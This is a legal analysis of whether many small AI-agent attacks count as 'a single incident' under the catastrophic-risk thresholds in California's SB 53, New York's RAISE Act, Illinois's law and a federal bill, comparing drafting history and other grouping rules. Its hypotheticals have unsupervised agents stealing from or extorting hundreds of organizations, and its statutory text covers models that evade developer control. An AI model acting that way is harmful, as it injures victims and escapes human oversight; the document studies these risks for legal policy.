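# Distributed AI attack campaigns and single-incident catastrophe thresholds

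## Which AI laws require a single incident, and what do they say?

Several American laws on advanced AI define catastrophic risk as the danger that an AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to the loss of more than $1 billion of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident". Developers must assess this risk, publish how they manage it and report the harm if it occurs. California enacted the definition in September 2025, and New York and Illinois adopted it in 2026. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would add it to federal law.

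Suppose a criminal tells a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to steal from companies, then leaves them to work unsupervised. Over six weeks the agents break into 400 organizations and take about $3 million from each. No single theft comes near the threshold, but together they total $1.2 billion. It is unclear whether this counts as one incident above the threshold or 400 incidents below it, because no court or regulator appears to have interpreted "single incident" in any of these laws so far. Any answer is therefore an argument from the text of the laws.

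The single-incident requirement is the rule that all the harm counted towards a threshold must come from one incident. A campaign is a set of separate attacks under one plan or by one operator, whether on the same day or over a year. Aggregation means adding up the harms of several events, such as 400 thefts, before comparing the total with the threshold. A developer or judge who aggregates harms needs a grouping rule to decide which events belong to the same incident.

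Diffuse harm differs from a campaign because it builds up across many people or interactions, with no common attack plan and no clear start or end. For example, a model might give slightly wrong medical advice to millions of users and seriously harm a few hundred of them over several years. Unlike the medical advice, the 400 break-ins have an operator, a plan, and a first and last victim, so a lawyer could at least call them an incident. An argument for including campaigns in the definition therefore need not extend to diffuse harm, and a good reason for excluding diffuse harm may not apply to campaigns.

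### The definition in California's SB 53

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its definitions are in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces online. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company or other person that has trained such a model or begun to. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

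The definition of catastrophic risk begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so it covers harm that could happen as well as harm that has. A developer may have to consider what sort of incident its model could cause, and address that risk, years before anyone is hurt. The section doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". On an ordinary reading, "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated, and "material" excludes remote or trivial ones.

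The definition also requires a risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model "will materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause, or even the main one. If the criminal in the example supplied stolen passwords and rented the servers, the model could still have made a material contribution. The definition also covers models that a company does not release, because it lists storage and use as well as deployment.

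The incident must also either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count toward the same total. The section has no formula for combining the two thresholds, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would, on the plain wording, meet neither.

After the thresholds comes the single-incident requirement, and attached to it is a list of what the model must be doing in that incident. This listed conduct takes three forms:

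- The model provides "expert-level assistance" to someone who is creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft here includes theft by false pretense, which means obtaining property by deception.
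- The model evades the control of its developer or its user.

California's definition treats human involvement differently for weapons and cyberattacks. A model's expert help with a chemical attack is listed conduct even if a terrorist directs every step. A cyberattack is listed only if the model acts without meaningful human involvement. Unless the model also escaped someone's control, a gang that chose each target itself and used the model as a skilled assistant would fall outside the definition however much it stole, and there would be no need to decide whether its break-ins were a single incident.

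The 400 break-ins meet the requirement that the AI act without supervision, because the criminal left the agents alone. They are cyberattacks and thefts, the model contributed materially to them, and together they caused over $1 billion in damage. If the developer could have foreseen such a use, the only element still in doubt is whether the break-ins count as a single incident.

California's single-incident requirement probably applies to deaths as well as property loss. A lawyer could argue that it covers only property loss, because the text has no comma between "property" and "arising from a single incident", and that 51 deaths therefore count however many incidents they come from. This argument is weak because the list of covered conduct, which includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, is attached to the same phrase. If the phrase didn't apply to deaths, the list wouldn't either,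 and the definition would cover any 51 deaths to which a frontier model materially contributed, including those from bad medical advice. The legislature is unlikely to have written so careful a list for property loss alone.

The section also excludes three sources of risk from the definition. The first is information that a model outputs, if much the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (the section's term for a general-purpose model of any size). This exclusion matters most for weapons assistance. It probably has little effect when an agent breaks into a network with a published technique, because the danger comes from the agent's actions rather than from information it gives anyone. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially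 contribute to the harm", which largely repeats the test of material contribution from the start of the definition. A campaign in which agents run ordinary hacking tools is therefore still covered, provided that the model contributed materially to the harm.

### What counts as property, and what counts as an incident

Section 22757.11 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so money in a bank account, cryptocurrency and valuable data can plausibly count, along with machines and buildings. The full Act, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not count a loss in the value of equity as damage to property or loss of it. If a company's shares lost $3 billion in value after a break-in, that loss would not count toward the total.

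A ransom payment fits the words "loss of, property" because the victim loses money it had. The sales that a factory misses while its computers are down fit less well, since the owner never had that money, and wages for staff who rebuild the network fall somewhere in between. The Act has no rule for these costs. For a campaign of cyberattacks, this can matter as much as the grouping rule, because an estimate that mixes stolen money with lost business cannot be compared directly with the $1 billion threshold.

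The Act does not define "incident" or "cyberattack" either. It does define "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report, as any of four events. The one that covers large-scale harm is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but the definition of catastrophic risk itself depends on "a single incident". The Act also has no time limit within which events must fall, no test of common authorship and no clause on aggregation. It therefore has no express rule for grouping the 400 break-ins, and the word "single" is the only textual basis for treating them separately.

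In the Act's findings, the legislators named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as dangers. These match the listed conduct fairly closely, but the legislators gave no reason there for limiting the definition to one incident. They also directed that the Act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which a court would have to weigh against the plain meaning of "single".

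By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies the law covers. AGORA's copy of the Act shows no such duty for "catastrophic risk", which determines the harms the law covers. The legislature can amend that definition at any time.

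### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition as California's law, with the same thresholds, listed conduct, exclusions and missing comma. The definition is in section 1420 of the General Business Law. New York enacted this amended version on 27 March 2026, replacing an earlier text with different wording, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states' laws count intangible property as property and exclude the loss of equity value in a separate section. Neither law defines "incident".

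New York and California differ in who could make a rule on which attacks count as one incident. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services administers the Act and may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". That power arguably covers such a rule, since developers cannot report an incident correctly without knowing what counts as one. An opponent would reply that the office may only implement the threshold, and that counting 400 break-ins as one incident would widen it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, has a narrower express power to designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state's own reporting rules.

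Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*; WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538), sets the thresholds at "more than 50 people or more than $1,000,000,000" and requires the harm to arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The list that follows, the exclusions and the rule on equity are the same as California's.

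Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three statutes, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The firm's summary lists fraud among the crimes. The Act instead names theft by false pretense, which covers much, but perhaps not all, of what people call fraud. If a swarm of agents ran thousands of small scams, the charge would have to fit that narrower term.

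The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though its main planning and audit duties begin a year later. Three states will then have laws in force that use the same undefined word. A ruling in one state would not bind courts in the others, but the wording is so similar that those courts would have good reason to consider the ruling.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would put the single-incident requirement into federal law. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps both thresholds, the words "a single incident" and the exclusions, but changes some of the listed conduct.

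| Part of the definition | California, New York and Illinois | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | A single incident | A single incident |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level assistance | Assistance that is not publicly available |
| Kinds of weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four, and cyber |
| Autonomous attacks and crimes | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | No meaningful human oversight or intervention |
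| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | Evading the developer or user |

The addition of a "cyber weapon" matters most for campaigns. Under the state laws, a model's help with hacking does not count while humans are meaningfully in charge. Under the bill, it could count if the model helped them develop or release a cyber weapon and the public could not get that kind of help elsewhere. The bill might therefore cover the gang that picks its own targets, which the state definitions leave out. The bill's definitions do not include "cyber weapon", so its reach is uncertain. Malicious software that wipes hospital computers surely qualifies, but a convincing set of phishing emails may not.

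The new federal test for assistance is also broader than the state test in one way and narrower in another. The state test requires "expert-level" help, while the federal test requires help that is "not publicly available." A model that gave a beginner modest but secret know-how could meet the federal test and fail the state one. Expert help that is already public would fail the federal test outright, though it would probably fail under state law too, because of the exclusion for public information.

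None of this relaxes the single-incident requirement. If anything, the bill strengthens it by putting a comma between "property" and "arising". With the comma, the phrase beginning with "arising" more naturally applies to deaths and injuries as well as property loss, which further weakens the argument that deaths need no single incident. A human-run campaign that fits the definition because of the words "cyber weapon" raises the same single-incident question as the 400 break-ins.

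### The duties that use the definition

All three state laws require a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize its assessments of those risks when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also protect certain employees who report a serious danger from such a risk. California repeats the definition in its Labor Code for these protections, with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". The federal bill would add outside assessors for the largest developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".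 The states' civil penalties apply to large frontier developers that fail in duties such as publishing and reporting, or that violate their own frameworks. These penalties do not compensate victims. In the example, the definition therefore determines what the developer had to look for and report to the state, but the 400 organizations would have to rely on other law to claim the stolen money.

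## What wording have other AI bills and incident laws used?

The limit to "a single incident" was a late addition to the state laws. An earlier California bill and an earlier version of SB 53 both allowed several attacks to be counted together, and the first version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed had no rule on the number of incidents. In Congress, a June 2026 draft omitted the phrase, and a bill seven weeks later restored it. Laws on hacking, company disclosure and banking have their own rules for grouping incidents, some with fixed time periods.

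### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against "critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in June of that year, gives the definition as it then stood. Critical harm could take four forms:

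- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that autonomously did something that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

Only the part on cyberattacks had a rule for counting incidents. It covered attacks occurring "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The committee's marked-up text shows that the version before the June amendments offered the same two alternatives in slightly different words.

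The bill did not define "related" or require the incidents to occur within a set period. Attacks by one operator under one plan would surely have qualified. Attacks by strangers who had found the same software flaw might have qualified too, since "related" does not require a common attacker.

The committee gave no reason for the words on related incidents, though it explained many of its amendments in detail. For example, it narrowed one exemption because the old wording might have excused the maker of "an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree" on the ground that the maker could have used a knife instead.

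The wording had changed again by the end of August. The version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that both houses passed covers damage from a model that conducts "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for one. It drops the phrase about incidents but still allows damage from several attacks to be added together.

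The new wording may even have allowed more incidents to be counted together. The earlier word, "related", requires some link between the incidents themselves. In the final text, the link could be the model. If one model carried out attacks for two criminals who had never heard of each other, a lawyer could call the attacks a series of cyberattacks by that model. The opposing argument is that "series" implies a connected sequence, and the crimes of two strangers aren't connected. Neither version had a time limit.

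Most of the 400 organizations in the example are probably not critical infrastructure, so the break-ins might have fallen outside this part of the definition. They would have fitted the part on crimes, which in the final text covered a model that acts with "limited human oversight" and causes property loss. That part did not mention incidents. At $3 million each, the thefts would have passed $500 million with the 167th victim. A developer could have objected that the legislature wrote "series" only in the part on critical infrastructure, and so must have meant the part on crimes to cover one crime at a time. But the part on crimes refers to "conduct", which can consist of many acts, and does not include the word "single".

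Some readers at the time assumed that damage from related incidents would be added together. Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, summarized critical harm as "$500 million in damages from related incidents, or mass casualties", which extends the cyberattack rule to every kind of damage. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He did not object to how the bill counted attacks.

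### How SB 53 lost "scheme, or course of conduct"

SB 53 dropped the ban on release and relied on publication and reporting instead. Its definition of catastrophic risk at first kept an express rule for campaigns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a 16 July hearing, describes the bill as amended on 8 July. In that version, the harm had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability of the model.

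"Scheme" most naturally means a plan, and the 400 break-ins follow one. California's stalking statute, section 646.9 of the Penal Code, defines "course of conduct" as two or more acts over a period of time, "however short", that show a continuity of purpose. SB 53 did not adopt that definition, but a court could have borrowed it. The July version thus had a usable rule for grouping events by a common plan or continuing purpose, however long they took.

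Eight weeks later, the definition referred only to an incident, and several other parts of it had also changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, describes the bill as amended on 5 September.

| Part of the definition | 8 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct | A single incident |
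| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts the attack or assists in it | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |

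Some of these edits broadened the bill. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and seriously injures 60 people in one release. The September text covers that attack, but the July text did not. If the terrorist instead carries out ten releases over two months and seriously injures 12 people in each, the total is 120. The July text plainly covered this as one scheme. The September text covers it only if ten releases can count as a single incident.

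The bill's coverage of cyberattacks narrowed in two ways between July and September. The July definition would have covered a gang that chose its own targets and used a model as an assistant, and it would have counted the gang's thefts together. By September, the cyberattack provision no longer covered attacks that the gang itself controlled, and it was doubtful whether thefts could be added together even when agents worked alone.

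Neither analysis gives a reason for removing "scheme, or course of conduct", but the July document explains the definition as a whole. It cites the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, which advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. It then describes the threshold as high, capturing "only the most dire situations". The committee wrote this about the July text, so it evidently thought a billion-dollar scheme could be dire enough.

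The September analysis lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One is "narrowing and refining various definitions", and the committee's example is merging "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The list does not mention the dropped words.

The deletion may have been one of the concessions to industry groups, which had opposed the bill. Or the drafters may have cut the phrase while rewriting the passage, because it stood directly before the reference to a dangerous capability that they were replacing. The committee's list fits a concession somewhat better, but it is not direct evidence of one. The September wording became law when Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA.

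### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Senate Bill 6953-B) in June 2025, before California had made its change. Like SB 1047, that text used the term "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

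The definition did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It set a total without saying which harms counted toward it, as it had no words such as "related", "series" or "scheme". On its plain wording, the 400 break-ins would have passed the threshold with the 334th theft.

Under the first RAISE Act, a developer was responsible for harm only if its use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled that harm. If another person's act intervened, the developer's activities also had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the developer had to be reasonably able to foresee that act and to prevent or mitigate it. This test would have partly served the purpose of a grouping rule. If a developer could not have foreseen or prevented a particular criminal's thefts, the total would have excluded them, whether they came from one campaign or several.

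Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the March 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's. She presented the agreed law as building on California's framework to give two leading technology states a common standard. That is a reason for using California's definition, but it does not explain why the definition should cover only a single incident.

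### The federal draft that left the phrase out

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a broad federal AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft has the same figures as the state laws and nearly the same list of conduct. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of those deaths, injuries or losses "as a result of a frontier model" doing one of the listed things. The words "single incident" do not appear.

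Under that draft, the 400 thefts could be added up. The thefts of two unrelated gangs whose agents ran on the same model arguably could be too, because the draft had no grouping rule to separate them. Its list of conduct would still have excluded most diffuse harm, such as bad medical advice, even without the word "single".

The draft may have been narrower than the state laws on causation. The state laws require only a material contribution to the harm, while the draft's phrase "as a result of" could require a closer connection. A campaign might therefore have met the draft's threshold more easily than the state laws' thresholds but failed on causation.

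The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, compares the draft with the state laws in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It notes the missing phrase but gives no reason for it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft from Rep. Trahan's office only lists "catastrophic risk" among the defined terms. The sponsors had also called the draft the start of a national conversation, so the omission is weaker evidence of a settled choice than an omission from a bill that a legislature has passed.

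The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, followed on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the frontier-oversight core of the draft and says it came seven weeks later. The bill again requires the harm to arise from "a single incident". It also restores the states' test of material contribution, their rule on equity and two of their exclusions, for public information and for harm from other software.

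The drafters therefore probably restored the states' language as a whole, rather than considering campaigns separately and deciding not to cover them. They may still have made that decision, since they changed the state text elsewhere, such as by adding cyber weapons, but kept "single incident".

The phrase's return in July also mattered more than it would have in June, because the reporting rules had changed. The June draft listed three critical safety incidents that developers would have to report: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a failure of measures to reduce risk, and loss of control. None of them depended on the amount of harm. If the agents behind the 400 break-ins had got past a model's safeguards, the developer would have had to report that failure even without knowing what the victims had lost. The July bill removed the failure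 of safeguards from the list and added harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which makes the single-incident requirement part of the reporting rules.

Supporters of the July bill praised other changes. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on outside audits of AI companies, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the sponsors had revised their text after "substantial engagement and feedback". Purser welcomed the bill's narrower limits on state law and its auditing rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the new bill from Rep. Trahan's office repeats "in a single incident" without comment.

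That summary suggests one possible motive. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk transparency and incident reporting, and the summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. A federal law that takes over this field from the states has some reason to cover the same harms as the existing state laws. The argument is not strong, however, because the June draft would also have overridden state laws on model development, yet it did not match the state definition.

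### Grouping rules outside AI

Other laws have long had rules for when several small events count as one large one. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is the closest parallel to a campaign against many victims. Under the Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), some offenses carry heavier penalties if they cause at least $5,000 of loss "during any 1-year period". When the federal government brings the case, the total may include loss from "a related course of conduct affecting 1 or more other protected computers". Almost any computer on the internet counts as protected.

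Congress added that clause in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 because, according to Department of Justice guidance to prosecutors, the earlier law was unclear about whether losses could be added together. The department gave the example of a hacker who enters five computers on ten different dates and causes only $1,000 of loss to each computer each time. If prosecutors could not add those losses together, it wrote, the hacker might have committed no federal crime.

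Only the government may use the clause, so a company that sues a hacker cannot rely on a related course of conduct to reach $5,000. The Act does not define "related". A separate provision applies, regardless of loss, if the offense damages ten or more protected computers within a year. A prosecutor would have little trouble bringing the 400 break-ins under the Act, because one operator carries them out under one plan in six weeks.

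The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, chose a looser test. Under rules it adopted in July 2023, a company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident can be one unauthorized occurrence or "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", with no set period within which the series must fall.

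The SEC's original 2022 proposal was broader. It would have required companies to disclose earlier incidents that were individually immaterial but had become material in the aggregate, even if the incidents were unrelated. Companies replied that they had too many minor events to track and total. The SEC then limited aggregation to related events, explaining that cyberattacks sometimes build up over time rather than happen as one discrete event.

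The SEC gave two examples of a series of related occurrences. In one, the same attacker makes many small, continuous attacks on a company, similar in timing and form. In the other, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability. A common attacker is therefore sufficient but not necessary. But all the occurrences must affect the information systems of the company that reports them. If an agent robbed 400 listed companies once each, every company would assess only its own loss, and the SEC's rule would not require anyone to report the combined loss of $1.2 billion.

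The European Union's rule for banks, insurers and other financial firms is the most exact. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since January 2025 and requires these firms to report major computer incidents to their supervisors. It defines an incident as "a single event or a series of linked events". Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, which sets out the criteria for a major incident, adds a rule for incidents that are not major by themselves. They count as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

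- they have occurred at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident

Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest are exempt. The regulation's stated reason is that repeated incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk, which explains why it links incidents by cause and not by attacker. Break-ins through the same unrepaired flaw count together even if different criminals carried them out. If one criminal uses different flaws, the break-ins may not count together unless a common weakness lies behind them. Like the SEC's rule, DORA applies to each firm separately and does not add up losses across the victims of a campaign.

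The federal Investigative Assistance for Violent Crimes Act of 2012 uses the same "single incident" wording as the AI laws. It allows the Attorney General to help state and local police investigate "mass killings", defined as "3 or more killings in a single incident". The Act does not specify how close in time or place the killings must be.

Congress had already dealt with killings spread over time in a 1998 law, section 540B of Title 28, which lets the FBI investigate serial killings at the request of local police. It defines them as a series of three or more killings whose common characteristics suggest a reasonable possibility that the same person or people committed them. The definition sets no time limit. Together, the two laws allow federal help whether someone kills three people in a shop or kills three people in three towns over a year.

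The two federal laws help a lawyer argue for a narrow reading of "single incident", since Congress used different words when it meant a series. The narrow wording did little harm there because killings that are not a single incident can still qualify under the other law. The state AI laws have no second definition for a series of attacks, so a campaign that falls outside "a single incident" cannot count as a catastrophic risk.

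| Text | What links the events | Period | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 (cyberattacks) | The incidents are "related" | None | All victims |
| SB 1047, final text (cyberattacks) | A "series" that a model conducts or gives instructions for | None | All victims |
| SB 53, July 2025 | A scheme or course of conduct | None | All victims |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | A related course of conduct | One year | All victims, in government cases |
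| SEC rules | The occurrences are "related" | None | One company |
| DORA | The same apparent root cause | Six months | One financial firm |
| Serial killings | Signs of the same killer or killers | None | All victims |
| Mass killings | No test beyond "a single incident" | None | All victims |

California's legislators had covered campaigns in SB 1047 and again in the July version of SB 53, so the final wording is unlikely to be an oversight. The federal sponsors also published a text without the single-incident limit before they introduced one with it. Drafters worried about adding up harm over an unlimited period could have copied the one-year period in the hacking statute or the six-month period in DORA.

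The wording does not show that anyone meant to exclude campaigns. A legislator who voted for the September text may have thought that a coordinated attack was obviously one incident and that "scheme" added nothing. New York and Illinois adopted wording that California had already settled, so California's deletion reveals little about what their legislators wanted. The laws outside AI don't clarify this intent either, because their grouping rules serve other purposes. The SEC's rule is meant to inform investors of a company's losses, and DORA's is meant to expose weak management in a bank. Only the hacking statute adds up the losses of one attacker's many separate victims, and its threshold is $5,000 rather than $1 billion.

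## Can a coordinated campaign be read as one incident?

Whether a campaign counts as one incident depends on the grouping rule a court or agency adopts. A campaign that reaches all its victims in one night can probably count, while one that takes most of a year probably cannot. These conclusions are based on the text and are not settled law.

### Four grouping rules

Suppose an operator tells AI agents to extort money from hospitals, then leaves them to work unsupervised. The agents hit 400 hospitals, 10 a week for 40 weeks. Each hospital loses $3 million of property, for a total of $1.2 billion. In 250 of the attacks, the agents get in through the same flaw in software that those hospitals share. Each of the other 150 attacks uses a different weakness.

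A grouping rule divides the attacks into groups, and each group counts as one incident. The campaign meets the threshold only if the total harm of some group exceeds it. If H₁ to Hₖ are the totals of the k groups and T is the threshold, the test is:

max(H₁, H₂, …, Hₖ) > T

Merging two groups can raise the largest total but never lower it. The choice of rule therefore matters only when the campaign as a whole exceeds the threshold and no single attack does. A court or agency might adopt any of four rules:

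| Which attacks form one incident | Largest group if the campaign takes 40 weeks | Largest group if it takes one night |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack is its own incident | $3 million | $3 million |
| Attacks close in time (here, in the same week) | $30 million | $1.2 billion |
| Attacks through the same flaw or model failure | $750 million | $750 million |
| Attacks under one plan or operator | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

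If the attacks are spread over 40 weeks, the campaign passes $1 billion only if a common plan is enough to make them one incident. If the agents hit all 400 hospitals in one night, the campaign also passes $1 billion under the time rule, and the other three answers stay the same.

The time rule could use a period other than a week. At $30 million a week, the largest group passes $1 billion only if the period is at least 34 weeks. A six-month period, as in the European rule for financial firms, would give about $780 million, and a one-year period, as in the US hacking statute, would give the full $1.2 billion. A court could instead hold that an incident ends only when the attacks pause for a week. These agents never pause that long, so all 400 attacks would form one group.

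The result under the third rule depends on which cause the court looks at. If the operator used the same trick to defeat the model's safeguards in all 400 attacks, a court that looked at the model's failure rather than the hospitals' software would count $1.2 billion. It would also have to include attacks by unrelated criminals who used the same trick.

Deaths and serious injuries are grouped the same way. Suppose the attacks disrupt care so badly that one patient dies at every fifth hospital, for a total of 80 deaths spread evenly across the campaign. Over 40 weeks, the largest groups under the four rules contain 1, 2, 50 and 80 deaths. Grouping attacks by flaw produces the group of 50, which is one death short because the laws require more than 50.

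### What people ordinarily call an incident

Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning. The most useful federal precedent on how people group events is Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Wooden v. United States* (2022). In 1997, William Wooden and three others broke into a storage building in Georgia and moved from unit to unit by breaking through the interior walls. He pleaded guilty to ten burglaries. Years later, he faced a much longer sentence for possessing a gun, under a law that applies to people with three violent felonies "committed on occasions different from one another". The government counted ten occasions, arguing that he could not have entered two units at once.

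The Supreme Court held that Wooden burglarized ten units on a single occasion. Kagan wrote that an ordinary observer would describe the burglaries that way and would never say they happened on ten occasions. She gave the example of a man who punches three people in a bar fight, where the whole fight is one occasion.

That law used the word "occasion", which Kagan explained as an event, occurrence, happening or episode. Her explanation would fit "incident" almost as well. She also called an armed robbery of six people in a restaurant "the restaurant incident", although it had led to six separate convictions. That usage is a problem for the rule that each attack is its own incident. The threshold for deaths and injuries is also a problem for the rule, since a single incident must harm more than 50 people to meet it.

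Kagan's test for grouping crimes has three main factors: how close they are in time, how close in place, and how much they share a character, scheme or purpose. One factor can be decisive. She noted that courts have nearly always treated offenses as separate when a person committed them a day or more apart or at a "significant distance".

Under this test, the 40-week campaign looks like many incidents. The overnight campaign is harder to classify. Its timing and purpose suggest one incident, but the 400 hospitals are in different towns, which suggests many. A lawyer could argue that distance matters less on a network, where one operator can reach every hospital from the same servers. *Wooden* is only an analogy, because the Court was interpreting a law on career criminals and relied partly on that law's history.

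New York has something close to a statutory definition of a single incident. Its Criminal Procedure Law limits repeated prosecutions for the same "criminal transaction", as Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman's opinion in *People v Lynch* (2015) explains. Several acts form one transaction if they are either so closely connected "in point of time and circumstance of commission" that they form a "single criminal incident", or so closely related in purpose that they form parts of a "single criminal venture". The current text has the same wording, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Criminal Procedure Law*.

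New York's legislature therefore had separate terms for the time rule and the plan rule, and used "incident" for the time rule. In *Lynch*, a man filed a false application for an identity card in June 2009 and showed the card to police almost five months later. The court found two transactions, but said that using the document on the day he applied for it would have made the case closer. Lippman also cited a decision that separated two drug sales to the same buyer, at the same place, 48 hours apart. By contrast, in *People v Duggins*, Read (2004) applied the same definition to a man who killed two people within 90 minutes, and upheld his conviction for killing them in one transaction.

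Even the New York test for a venture might not cover the hospitals. Lippman reserved it for "integrated, interdependent acts" such as those in a drug-trafficking organization, where each person's part depends on the success of the whole. He cited a case in which running a business that sold false documents did not turn separate offenses into one transaction. If the agents used passwords from one hospital to enter the next, the attacks would be more interdependent. Kagan similarly noted that each of Wooden's burglaries helped with the next.

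Another New York law, the racketeering statute, defines a "pattern of criminal activity" as three or more criminal acts that, among other conditions, are not "isolated incidents". A common scheme or plan can link the acts, as FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law* shows. Employment lawyers also distinguish single incidents from patterns. JD Supra's *One Strike and You’re Out* describes a 2017 ruling that an employee can sue over a single severe incident without proving a pattern of harassment.

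A New York court does not have to apply any of these definitions to the AI law, whose wording came from California. They are still good evidence of how lawyers use the word, and they support the time rule and count against the plan rule. Insurance law is less helpful because courts have disagreed about similar shootings. Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Parkland Mass Shooting Constitutes a Single Occurrence* (2025) does report one ruling that rejected an insurer's attempt to count each gunshot that caused an injury as a separate occurrence.

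### What the word "single" does

A lawyer might argue that "a single incident" includes several incidents because, under a general rule of interpretation, a singular word in a statute also covers the plural. The rule appears in California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's definitions, in section 35 of New York's General Construction Law, and in the federal Dictionary Act, at the start of the US Code.

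That argument is weak. The rule does not apply when the context points to a different meaning, and the word "single" would have no effect if it could mean "several". Section 1858 of California's Code of Civil Procedure also bars judges from omitting "what has been inserted" in a statute.

The rule would not allow harm from separate incidents to be added together even if the word "single" were absent. In *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021), the government had sent an immigrant two documents that together contained the information required in "a notice to appear". The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The Dictionary Act lets a law about a notice apply to many notices, but it does not turn several incomplete documents into one notice. By the same logic, the AI laws cover a model that causes five separate billion-dollar incidents, but they do not count 400 small incidents as one large one.

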